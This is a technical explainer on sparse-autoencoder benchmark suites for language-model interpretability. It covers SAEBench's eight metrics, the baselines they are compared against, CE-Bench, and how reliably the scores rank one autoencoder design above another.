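# Sparse-autoencoder benchmark suites: comparing autoencoders with each other and with other methods

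## What sparse autoencoders are and what they can be compared with

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, hoping to break that activity into pieces a person can understand. Many designs have appeared since 2023. To find out which is best, their inventors use benchmark suites, which are fixed collections of tests that give every SAE a score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) has become the field's standard suite.

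A sparse-autoencoder (SAE) benchmark suite mostly compares SAEs with one another. Someone who has to find the French documents in a large archive can also choose from many tools that don't use an SAE. Whether a high rank in the suite matters to that person depends on which methods the suite compares.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer takes the list as input and adds its output back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE papers use, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token and runs through 26 layers. Most benchmarked SAEs work on the residual stream at a single layer near the middle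 of the model.

A model that continues French text in French must carry some information about the language in the numbers it computes. Examining one neuron (a single unit inside a layer) at a time sometimes reveals that information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that found individual neurons detecting French text. But many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In a small one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

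One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is whatever the model itself represents, such as "is written in French", and the hypothesis treats each one as a direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small artificial networks store features this way, though they thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

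Shi and colleagues give a small example in which three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the reading along its own direction is t and the reading along each of the others is −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers all three values exactly. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the result looks the same as no activity. The scheme works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Features that represent languages suit it well, because a text is rarely in both French and Korean.

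### The autoencoder and its variants

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Write x for the activation vector of one token. The encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors of offsets, all learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Each latent has an activation value, which changes from token to token, and a decoder direction, which is its column of D and is the same for every token. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation value, plus the offset c. The term "latent" leaves open whether the entry matches a feature of the model, which has to be tested.

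In the original design, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a very large number of tokens (500 million for the SAEs in SAEBench). The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how bad the reconstruction is. The penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Designers also hold each decoder direction to length one, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty for free by halving z and doubling D.

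The quantity that researchers care about is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. An SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 uses about one latent in 800 at a time. Training by gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, because a count moves in jumps, so the penalty on ‖z‖₁ stands in for it. This substitution has a cost, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate with a single latent. If its correct value is 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1/2. The SAE reports half the true value even though a perfect answer was available. They call this bias shrinkage, and much of the later design work tries to avoid it or to control L0 more directly. These are the main designs that suites rank:

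- ReLU is the original recipe above.
- Gated SAEs, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, use one path to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how strongly, with the penalty on the on/off path only.
- TopK SAEs, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k and removes the need for a penalty.
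- BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch of tokens. The count averages k, but, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows, it varies a good deal from one token to the next.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold. Below the threshold the latent outputs zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest their latents. The first group has to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group containing the first has to do so, and so on up to the full width.

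The nesting addresses a fault called absorption. Training for sparsity encourages an SAE to use one latent where two would be accurate. On a French contract, for example, a latent for French legal text might fire while the general French latent does not, for no reason a user could guess. Shi and colleagues report that on a test using the first letters of words, Matryoshka training cut absorption on Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05, while the share of variance that the SAE explained fell by two percentage points.

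### Why nobody can score an SAE directly

The Matryoshka SAE's slightly worse reconstruction does not settle whether it is better or worse overall. Reconstruction is the easiest thing to measure, but reconstruction at a given L0 cannot be the whole goal. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation. Nobody would learn anything from such an SAE. The Gated design is a less extreme example. It needed about half as many active latents as the ReLU design for comparable fidelity, but a blinded comparison by human raters did not establish that either design had more interpretable latents.

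The direct test would be to compare the latents with the model's true features, but nobody has a list of those for a language model. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to use as test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data, did not generally track how interpretable the results seemed. They instead combined manual inspection, counts of how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models.

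*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a field that still relies on proxies, which are scores that should rise as an SAE improves but do not measure how well it matches the true features. One proxy is how accurately a few latents classify text. Another is how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it will fire.

Artificial data partly solves this problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations from a known list of directions, so that they can check an SAE's latents against that list. They present this as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails on data built from directions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence that a design will work, since real features may not behave like the artificial ones.

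### Five kinds of comparator

A score on any proxy means little without something to compare it with. Suppose the task is to decide whether a text is in French. A common way to test an SAE on this is k-sparse probing, which averages each latent over the text, finds the k latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts, and trains a simple classifier on those k averages alone. With k = 1, the test measures how well a single latent detects French. The result can be compared with at least five kinds of things.

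| Comparator | In the French example | What the comparison tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Another SAE | The best latent of an SAE with a different design | Which design isolates "French" better |
| Reference representation | The best single neuron, principal component or residual-stream channel | Whether latents are better units than ones that cost almost nothing |
| Null control | The best latent of an SAE with random decoder directions | How much of the score needs learned features |
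| Task competitor | A linear classifier on the whole activation, or a prompt that asks a language model which language it is | Whether someone who wants French documents should use an SAE |
| Skyline | A classifier with far more labelled text than the user will have | How much room for improvement is left |

Comparing one SAE with another is a within-family comparison. It is fair only if little else differs, so Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the same data in the same order. This is the right comparison for someone who has already decided to use an SAE, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use one, because even the better SAE may be poor at detecting French.

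The easiest comparison with a non-SAE method for an SAE to pass is with a reference representation, such as principal components or residual-stream channels. A principal component is a direction along which activations vary a lot, and a residual-stream channel is one of the 2,304 numbers in the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues give a good example of an SAE passing this kind of test. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. They chose this example because it was easy to analyse, so it is weak evidence about the typical latent.

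Such comparisons can favor the SAE, because an SAE with 65,000 latents has about 28 times as many candidates as there are channels, and the tester picks the best one after seeing the labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) argues that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A null control keeps the number of candidates the same but removes some of the learning. One version fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains everything else. Another trains an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights. If the control scores nearly as well as the SAE being tested, the score is poor evidence that the SAE has learned the model's features. It does not prove that the SAE has failed to learn them, because the trained parts of the control still learn something.

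None of this matters much to the person with the archive, who wants French documents and doesn't care whether the evidence for French sits in one place. For that job, the natural alternative to an SAE is a dense linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the whole activation vector. The probe can combine weak evidence of French from all 2,304 numbers, while the SAE method uses only one latent or a handful. Comparing the two is therefore hardly a fair test of how neatly the SAE isolates French, but it is a fair test of which tool to use.

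A dense linear probe is a competitor when it is trained on labels the user has, but it can also serve as a skyline, or upper reference point, when it is trained on labels the user could never obtain. Skylines help explain failures. Shi and colleagues report that when researchers looked for strategy concepts in a chess-playing model, linear probes did poorly on 6 of 15 concepts, and SAEs did worst on those same concepts. The model may hardly represent them, so the poor results should not all be attributed to the SAEs.

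The linear probe's score is only a practical benchmark, though, and an SAE could in principle beat it. Suppose a model stores two rare features in one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear readout explains exactly half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A readout that sets negative values to zero, as a ReLU encoder does, approaches a perfect score as the features become rarer. So a feature can be present even if a linear probe detects it poorly.

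Reference representations, task competitors and skylines are all external baselines, which are non-SAE methods evaluated on the same test. Both kinds of null control include an SAE, so they are not external baselines.

### Usefulness, quality and recovery

An SAE is useful for a task if people can do the task better with it than without it. The size of the improvement is the marginal gain:

marginal gain = best result with SAEs added − best result with the methods already available

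The "best result with SAEs added" includes combinations, such as a classifier that takes both the latents and the raw activation as input, so it measures something different from a ranking. In a hypothetical example, the best latent of one SAE identifies French with 90% accuracy, a rival SAE reaches 85%, the best channel of the reference representation 65%, and a dense linear probe 98%. The first SAE beats both its rival and the reference representation, but if adding it to the probe still gives 98%, its marginal gain is zero. If the combination reaches 98.5%, the gain is half a percentage point, even though the SAE alone scored eight points below the probe.

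A dense linear probe is available only to a researcher who has labelled examples and has thought to look for a particular concept, such as French. An SAE can be trained without labels or a chosen concept. This is the best argument for having one, because a researcher can browse its latents and find something nobody would have thought to label. Existing methods may be weak at this kind of discovery, and the gain from an SAE may be large. A test that supplies the concept and the labels in advance, as the French one does, cannot measure that gain.

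Quality as an SAE means reconstructing activations accurately from few latents and making those latents interpretable. Suites rank SAEs on proxies for this, but good scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%.

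Recovering a model's features does not guarantee that an SAE is useful either. A latent that matched the model's French feature perfectly would be a real scientific result, but the person with the archive might still do just as well with a linear probe. An SAE may also be useful without recovering the model's features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the value of SAEs does not depend on the superposition hypothesis being true, because a faithful, sparse and interpretable description of a model's activations could help people understand or change the model even if it left out some of the computation.

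## What SAEBench measures and which comparators it already contains

SAEBench consists of a collection of more than 200 SAEs and software that scores any SAE on eight metrics. Nearly all of its published results compare SAEs with each other, but the charts all include principal components as well, and neurons, raw channels and ordinary linear probes appear in some places. The suite mostly lacks the methods people would use for practical tasks if SAEs did not exist.

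### The SAEs and the rules of the contest

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven SAE designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal. P-anneal is a ReLU SAE whose sparsity penalty becomes more like a count of active latents during training. Each design comes in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity, with target L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, an open model less than a tenth of the size.

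SAEBench covers a wide range of L0 because many scores rise or fall with L0 whatever the design. Comparing one SAE at an L0 of 40 with another at 320 would mostly show the effect of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise anyone developing a new design to train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable older designs.

SAEBench is also meant to run without human help and take an hour or two per SAE. On one consumer graphics card, its eight metrics take about 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents, after two and a half hours of set-up that can be reused for later SAEs. This speed limits what the suite can test. Several metrics use only stored activations, and none involves a person trying to learn something about a model with an SAE's help.

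### Reconstruction and interpretability

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when it has to run on the SAE's reconstruction. The test uses the model's cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The software computes this loss three times: with the model untouched (H_orig), with the activation at one layer replaced by its reconstruction (H*), and with that activation set to zero (H₀). Then

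loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

A score of 1 means that the model's loss is as low with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than deleting the activation. For example, one SAE in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80. Its page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, is *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The page lists a loss of 2.94 with the original activation, 3.05 with the reconstruction and 12.44 with the activation deleted, so the score is 9.39/9.50, or 0.99.

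The same SAE explains only 75% of the variance in the activations, even though that score looks nearly perfect. Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that far smaller increases barely lower the score. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.95, almost nine times as much as this one does, would still score 0.90.

Automated interpretability measures how well a short description predicts when a latent fires. GPT-4o-mini reads passages in which the latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes the description. A judge, also GPT-4o-mini, then gets the description and 14 unmarked passages: the two that activate the latent most, two from its other active passages with a preference for strong ones, and ten random ones. The judge picks the passages it predicts will activate the latent. The score is the share of the 14 it classifies correctly, averaged over 1,000 latents.

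The Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.83 on this test. A judge that picked no passages would usually score 10/14, or 0.71, because it would be right about the ten random ones.

### Finding a concept

The suite runs k-sparse probing on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The classifiers identify professions from biographies, the language of European Parliament proceedings, programming languages, news topics, and the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut to 128 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, since a concept that maps to a single latent is easiest for a person to use.

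The absorption metric looks for general latents that fail to fire because a more specific one has taken over. It uses spelling, because the first letter of every token is known. For the letter S, the procedure is:

1. Train a logistic-regression probe on the model's activations to detect tokens that start with S, and treat its direction as the true direction of "starts with S".
2. Use k-sparse probing to find the main latent for S. Add further latents as long as each one improves the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, by more than 0.03.
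3. Take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly, and find those where the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the full activation contains.
4. On those tokens, work out how much of the SAE's total contribution along the probe direction comes from other latents.

A latent's contribution is its activation value multiplied by the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe direction. Suppose that on the token "short" the main S latent contributes 1 and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3. The absorption score for that token is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. The final score is the average across tokens, counting those without absorption as 0. The charts show one minus this average, so that higher is better.

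### Editing the model and its classifiers

The other four metrics change some latents and measure the effect. RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues designed in 2024 for interpretability methods in general, tests whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing other facts about it. For example, the SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". A trained mask selects some latents, and the software copies their values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. If the mask selects latents for "country", the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The cause score is the rate of successful changes, the isolation score is the rate at which other facts survive, and the RAVEL score is their average. An edit that did nothing would therefore score close to 0.5.

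The mask needs 7,000 labelled examples, so RAVEL tests how useful an SAE is to someone who already has a lot of labelled data.

The unlearning metric uses WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The software selects latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets each one to a large negative value whenever it fires. It tries 16 settings, discards any under which accuracy on unrelated subjects such as history and geography drops below 99%, and keeps the one with the lowest biology accuracy. Both accuracies count only questions that the model originally answered correctly in every order of the options.

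Pushing latents to unusual values can change a model's behaviour even if those latents carry only part of the target concept. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a stricter test, so they added two metrics that set latents to zero. Zeroing latents removes a concept only if the chosen latents hold all of it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The training set has biographies of male professors and female nurses and nobody else, so a linear probe trained to tell professors from nurses picks up gender as well. The software finds the latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero and tests the biased classifier on a balanced set with all four combinations. The score is

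SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the edit, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. With invented figures, suppose that the biased classifier gets 0.60, the oracle 0.95 and the edited classifier 0.75. Then SCR = (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.15/0.35, or 0.43. The edit has closed 43% of the gap. An edit that damages the classifier gets a negative score.

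Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. Take five professions and train one probe for each. Write A_j for the accuracy of the probe for profession j, and A_i,j for its accuracy after the software has zeroed the latents most relevant to profession i. A good SAE lets the user wreck the dentist probe without touching the accountant probe:

TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_i,j) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_i,j)

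The paper writes both differences with the opposite sign, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but the scores on Neuronpedia follow the sign used here. For the Gemma Scope SAE, zeroing 20 latents lowers the intended probe's accuracy by 0.07 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.01, for a TPP of 0.06. Zeroing 500 latents lowers them by 0.41 and 0.02, for a TPP of 0.39. So the edits are quite selective, but 20 latents hold only a small part of what the probe uses. The main SAEBench charts use 20 latents for both SCR and TPP because a person could still inspect that many by hand.

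### Which SAE wins

Among the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, at ordinary levels of sparsity, Matryoshka does best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and k-sparse probing. On k-sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues more cautiously call it "near best" in their blog post, and wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 score highest when k = 1. Matryoshka's lead is clearest on SCR and absorption, where Karvonen and colleagues put it at 30 to 40%.

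At an L0 below 100, the designs rank on loss recovered, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Judging them by reconstruction alone, as most earlier work did, would have put Matryoshka, the eventual winner, fifth out of seven. This is the suite's most valuable result, and it requires no comparison with methods other than autoencoders.

The same conflict appears as SAEs get wider. They reconstruct better and their latents are easier to describe, but most designs do worse on absorption and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a wide SAE splits a broad concept into many narrow latents, so no small group covers it, while the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE preserve some broad latents. They also considered whether scores fall only because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, but the decline persisted when they zeroed more latents.

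Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappears on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. The best sparsity also depends on the metric, since TPP and RAVEL scores are highest at an L0 above 400, while interpretability is often better at low L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They do not merge the metrics into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

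SAEBench's rankings of SAE designs depend partly on how well each design was trained, as a correction to its early results shows. In the test version of December 2024, ReLU SAEs suffered less from absorption than newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their training recipe for ReLU SAEs, which now showed the most absorption of all. They believe absorption had looked low in the older SAEs because many of their latents were dead, meaning that they never fired.

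### What else takes the tests

The most common comparator that isn't a sparse autoencoder is principal component analysis (PCA), which appears in all of Karvonen and colleagues' charts. They computed the components from 200 million activations and treated each one as a latent.

PCA is a weak baseline on some metrics and an odd one on others. Like raw channels, principal components are far fewer than the latents of a wide SAE. The PCA "encoder" also uses all its components on every token, for an L0 of about 2,304, so its reconstruction and loss recovered are perfect by construction and therefore uninformative. A version limited to 80 components per token would be a fairer comparison with an SAE at an L0 of 80, but the suite doesn't include one. PCA is more informative for k-sparse probing, where both methods may use only k units. There the SAEs' advantage grows substantially as k increases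 from 1 to 5.

SAEBench probably includes PCA because PCA fits its software. According to *SAE Bench*, the suite's page on the Python package index PyPI, the tests accept any object that can encode an activation and decode it again, which PCA can do. A prompt that asks a language model whether a text is in French has no decoder, so there is no obvious way to run it through the tests.

For probing, SAEBench also compares SAEs with the raw channels of the residual stream. The best single channel at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B averages 0.65, and all the SAEs in the suite do significantly better. For automated interpretability, Karvonen and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with neurons, principal components and raw channels, and the SAEs clearly outperformed all three. They also ran a null control with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model.

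RAVEL has the most demanding comparator, a supervised method that learns its own directions from labelled examples instead of choosing among an SAE's latents. This method scores 0.87, and Karvonen and colleagues call it a skyline. But the SAE's mask needs labelled examples too, so a user who can run the SAE version already has the sort of data that the supervised method needs and could use that method instead.

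Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks. They kept those tasks to cover a wide range of criteria, and they describe k-sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic tests, which need not correspond to anything a practitioner does. This is a reasonable defence, but a list of which baseline wins which task, and by how much, would have helped. The appendix they cite for details gives the RAVEL skyline but no such list.

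The table below lists the comparators other than PCA. The right-hand column is a judgement about what someone with the corresponding practical aim would otherwise use.

| Metric | Comparators present, besides PCA | Missing task competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The untouched model and a zeroed activation, as the ends of the scale | Other compression methods at the same L0, such as clustering |
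| Automated interpretability | Neurons and raw channels | A language model that reads the texts directly and reports patterns |
| k-sparse probing | Raw channels; a dense linear probe in the results files | The dense linear probe as a named contestant; prompting |
| Absorption | A logistic-regression probe, used as the true direction | None needed for a diagnostic test |
| RAVEL | A supervised skyline, 0.87 | A prompt that states the changed fact; model-editing methods |
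| Unlearning | The unedited model | Specialised unlearning methods |
| SCR | The biased probe and an oracle probe, as the ends of the scale | Removal of the gender direction straight from the activations |
| TPP | The probes before the edit | Removal of each class's probe direction |

Linear probes appear in four of the eight rows. Absorption, SCR and TPP use them to evaluate SAEs, whether to define the true direction, set the top of the scale or measure the damage. The suite seldom reports how well the same probes would perform as an alternative to SAEs.

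### The dense probe in the results files

For probing, SAEBench's software also trains a dense linear probe on the same 35 tasks and saves its accuracy next to the SAE's. Neuronpedia displays the dense probe's accuracy for the Gemma Scope SAE under the label "LLM Test Accuracy". Results files on Hugging Face also include it for one Matryoshka SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and a related one at layer 23. Neither Matryoshka SAE belongs to the collection that Karvonen and colleagues trained, but the scores for all three SAEs come from the same test.

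| SAE | Best raw channel | Best latent | Best five latents | Dense linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, layer 12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Matryoshka, layer 12 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Matryoshka, layer 23 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Whether the Gemma Scope SAE looks better or worse depends on the comparator. Its best latent is 11 points ahead of the best raw channel but 19 points behind the dense probe. Karvonen and colleagues quote the 0.65 when they discuss probing on Gemma-2-2B. The only dense-probe accuracy in their text is 94% for another model, Pythia-1B, in the appendix on random models.

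Averages also hide a lot of variation between tasks. On language identification at layer 12, the Hugging Face file lists scores of 0.65 for the best channel, 0.73 for the best latent, 0.997 for five latents and 0.9996 for the dense probe. So five latents would serve the person with the archive of French documents nearly as well as the probe. At layer 23, a single raw channel scores 0.97 on the same task, and the best latent improves on it by less than three points.

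On programming languages at layer 12, the best latent is worse than the best channel, at 0.61 against 0.66. The gap is largest for HTML, where the chosen latent is right 56% of the time and the chosen channel 78%. The dense probe is 99% accurate on HTML, so the information is present.

A score of 0.76 may well be the best in a chart of SAEs, but nobody with labelled data would choose that classifier over the dense probe. The dense probe can use the whole activation, though, so its higher score doesn't mean that the SAEs have failed at k-sparse probing.

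The software has since moved a little in this direction. The current version lists a second k-sparse probing test, the "SAE Probes version". According to PyPI's *sae probes*, the package of that name can train baseline probes directly on a model's activations, including when labels are scarce or one class is rare.

### Comparators before SAEBench

SAEBench tends to use reference representations that need little computation, a practice that dates from the first papers on SAEs for language models. Bricken and colleagues compared their latents with the neurons of the same layer, both by hand and with descriptions that a language model wrote and tested. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used automated interpretability to compare latents with the model's own channels, random directions, and principal and independent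 components. These comparisons were sensible at the time because the claim at issue was that latents are easier to interpret than the units a model comes with, and neurons are the right comparator for that claim.

In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda set a stricter test by comparing SAEs with a supervised dictionary of directions. They built the dictionary for a task in which GPT-2 has to work out which person a sentence refers to, which was possible because researchers already understood much of how the model does this. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this approach needs detailed knowledge of each task, so it is hard to scale up to a general suite.

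Outside comparators have been scarcest for reconstruction, and one informal experiment shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. A researcher applied K-means clustering to the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small model with 512 channels. K-means sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the centre of its group, so it is in effect an SAE with one active latent (an L0 of 1). With as many groups as the SAEs had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000), K-means at first appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match it.

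Two readers then found errors in the calculation. The researcher had forgotten to subtract the mean, which made little difference, and had defined explained variance differently from Neuronpedia, which made a large difference. Some definitions, for example, add up the errors across all channels before dividing by the variance, while others divide channel by channel and then average. These can give quite different results for the same reconstruction if a few channels vary far more than the rest.

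With matching definitions, clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance, similar to basic SAEs and below the better ones, which often exceed 90%. A mixture of PCA and clustering also did about as well as the basic SAEs. One reader got a comparable result on GPT-2, with about 87% for clustering and 95% for an SAE with an L0 of 32.

The researcher concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs, which seems right. Clustering gives each activation a single label, so it cannot represent a text as both French and legal, and its good score is not a reason to use it. The experiment does suggest that high explained variance is poor evidence that activations are sums of sparse features, because clustering achieves most of that explained variance without assuming they are.

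### CE-Bench

The main alternative to SAEBench's interpretability test, *CE-Bench*, compares SAEs only with other SAEs. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed it to score interpretability without using a language model as judge. They used GPT-4.1 once, to write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects, each pair describing its subject in opposite ways. For example, one story about a computer describes an immensely powerful machine, and its partner describes a device that cannot add two numbers.

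The benchmark averages each latent's activation over each story. The contrastive score is the largest difference in any latent's average between the two stories of a pair. The independence score is the largest difference between any latent's average for a story and its average over the whole dataset. The final score adds these two scores and subtracts 0.25 times the SAE's sparsity term, which is larger for SAEs with more active latents.

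Gulko and colleagues validated this score by checking whether it ranks 48 SAEs in the same order as SAEBench's automated interpretability score. The two agree on 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and their rank correlation is 0.71. Without the sparsity penalty, the figures are 70% and 0.55. The penalty weight of 0.25 was chosen because it gave the best agreement on these same SAEs, so the higher figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat. The comparison also leaves out Matryoshka, which did best overall on SAEBench, because Gulko and colleagues had no SAEBench interpretability scores for it.

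The SAEBench scores that Gulko and colleagues call "ground truth" measure how well GPT-4o-mini predicts activations from its own descriptions. CE-Bench therefore uses fewer resources to approximate another ranking of sparse autoencoders against each other, and it inherits any errors in that ranking.

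## How reliably the metrics rank one autoencoder above another

Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of SAEBench's eight metrics, and designers of new SAEs now try to beat such scores, often by small margins. A small margin matters only if the metric would rank the SAEs the same way again and the ranking reflects their quality. Chanin checked both conditions for six of the suite's evaluations: k-sparse probing, the newer probing test sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin left out absorption, because it diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, because it needs chat models.

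### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed controls incidental choices inside a test, such as which latents it samples, so any spread in the scores is noise.

The spread determines how far apart two SAEs must score before one run of each can separate them. If a metric's scores have standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation σ√2. With σ known exactly, 95% confidence would require a difference of 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, written s, so the multiplier has to come from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.776 instead of 1.96:

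minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For k-sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so two SAEs' scores must differ by at least 0.035. The table applies the same rule to other metrics. For SCR and TPP, it uses scores at 20 latents, as SAEBench's main charts do.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
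| k-sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| k-sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause score alone | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

TPP is clearly the least reliable metric. Its minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so another SAE would have to score more than twice as high for a single run of each to tell them apart. SCR is more reliable, and Matryoshka's lead of 30 to 40% on it would be at least 0.08 at scores like these, which is too large to be this kind of noise.

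The RAVEL score hardly varies because it averages two scores, cause and isolation, and one rises when the other falls. Each varies by almost 0.02 on its own, so someone who cares only about successful edits would need a much larger difference between two autoencoders to rank them than the steadiness of the average suggests.

These thresholds are rules of thumb. Chanin found a similar pattern for SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but the standard deviation of a metric can differ by a factor of two between SAEs. The thresholds also apply to a single planned comparison. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so we would expect about one pair to pass by chance even if all seven designs were equally good.

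Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. With S runs, it becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The threshold is then about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. The audit reports 1.6s and 1.0s, but those figures do not follow from its own formula.

### Scores that fall during training

Scoring one finished SAE repeatedly cannot show whether a metric gives better SAEs higher scores. Chanin therefore trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with either 50 or 100 active latents per token.

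Reconstruction, both probing tests, automated interpretability and the RAVEL score improved with training, but SCR and TPP often did not. With 50 or more latents zeroed, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. With 20 latents zeroed, TPP rose slightly for three of the four, while SCR fell by 0.065 to 0.070 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Their total drop over the whole run is about three times the minimum reliable difference for SCR.

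Chanin treats a falling score as a sign that the metric is responding to something other than quality. This is reasonable, but it assumes that more training makes an SAE better in every respect. SCR also tends to fall as SAEs get wider, perhaps because broad concepts split up. Longer training might have the same effect, in which case the fall in SCR would reflect a real loss, but only data with known features can settle whether it does.

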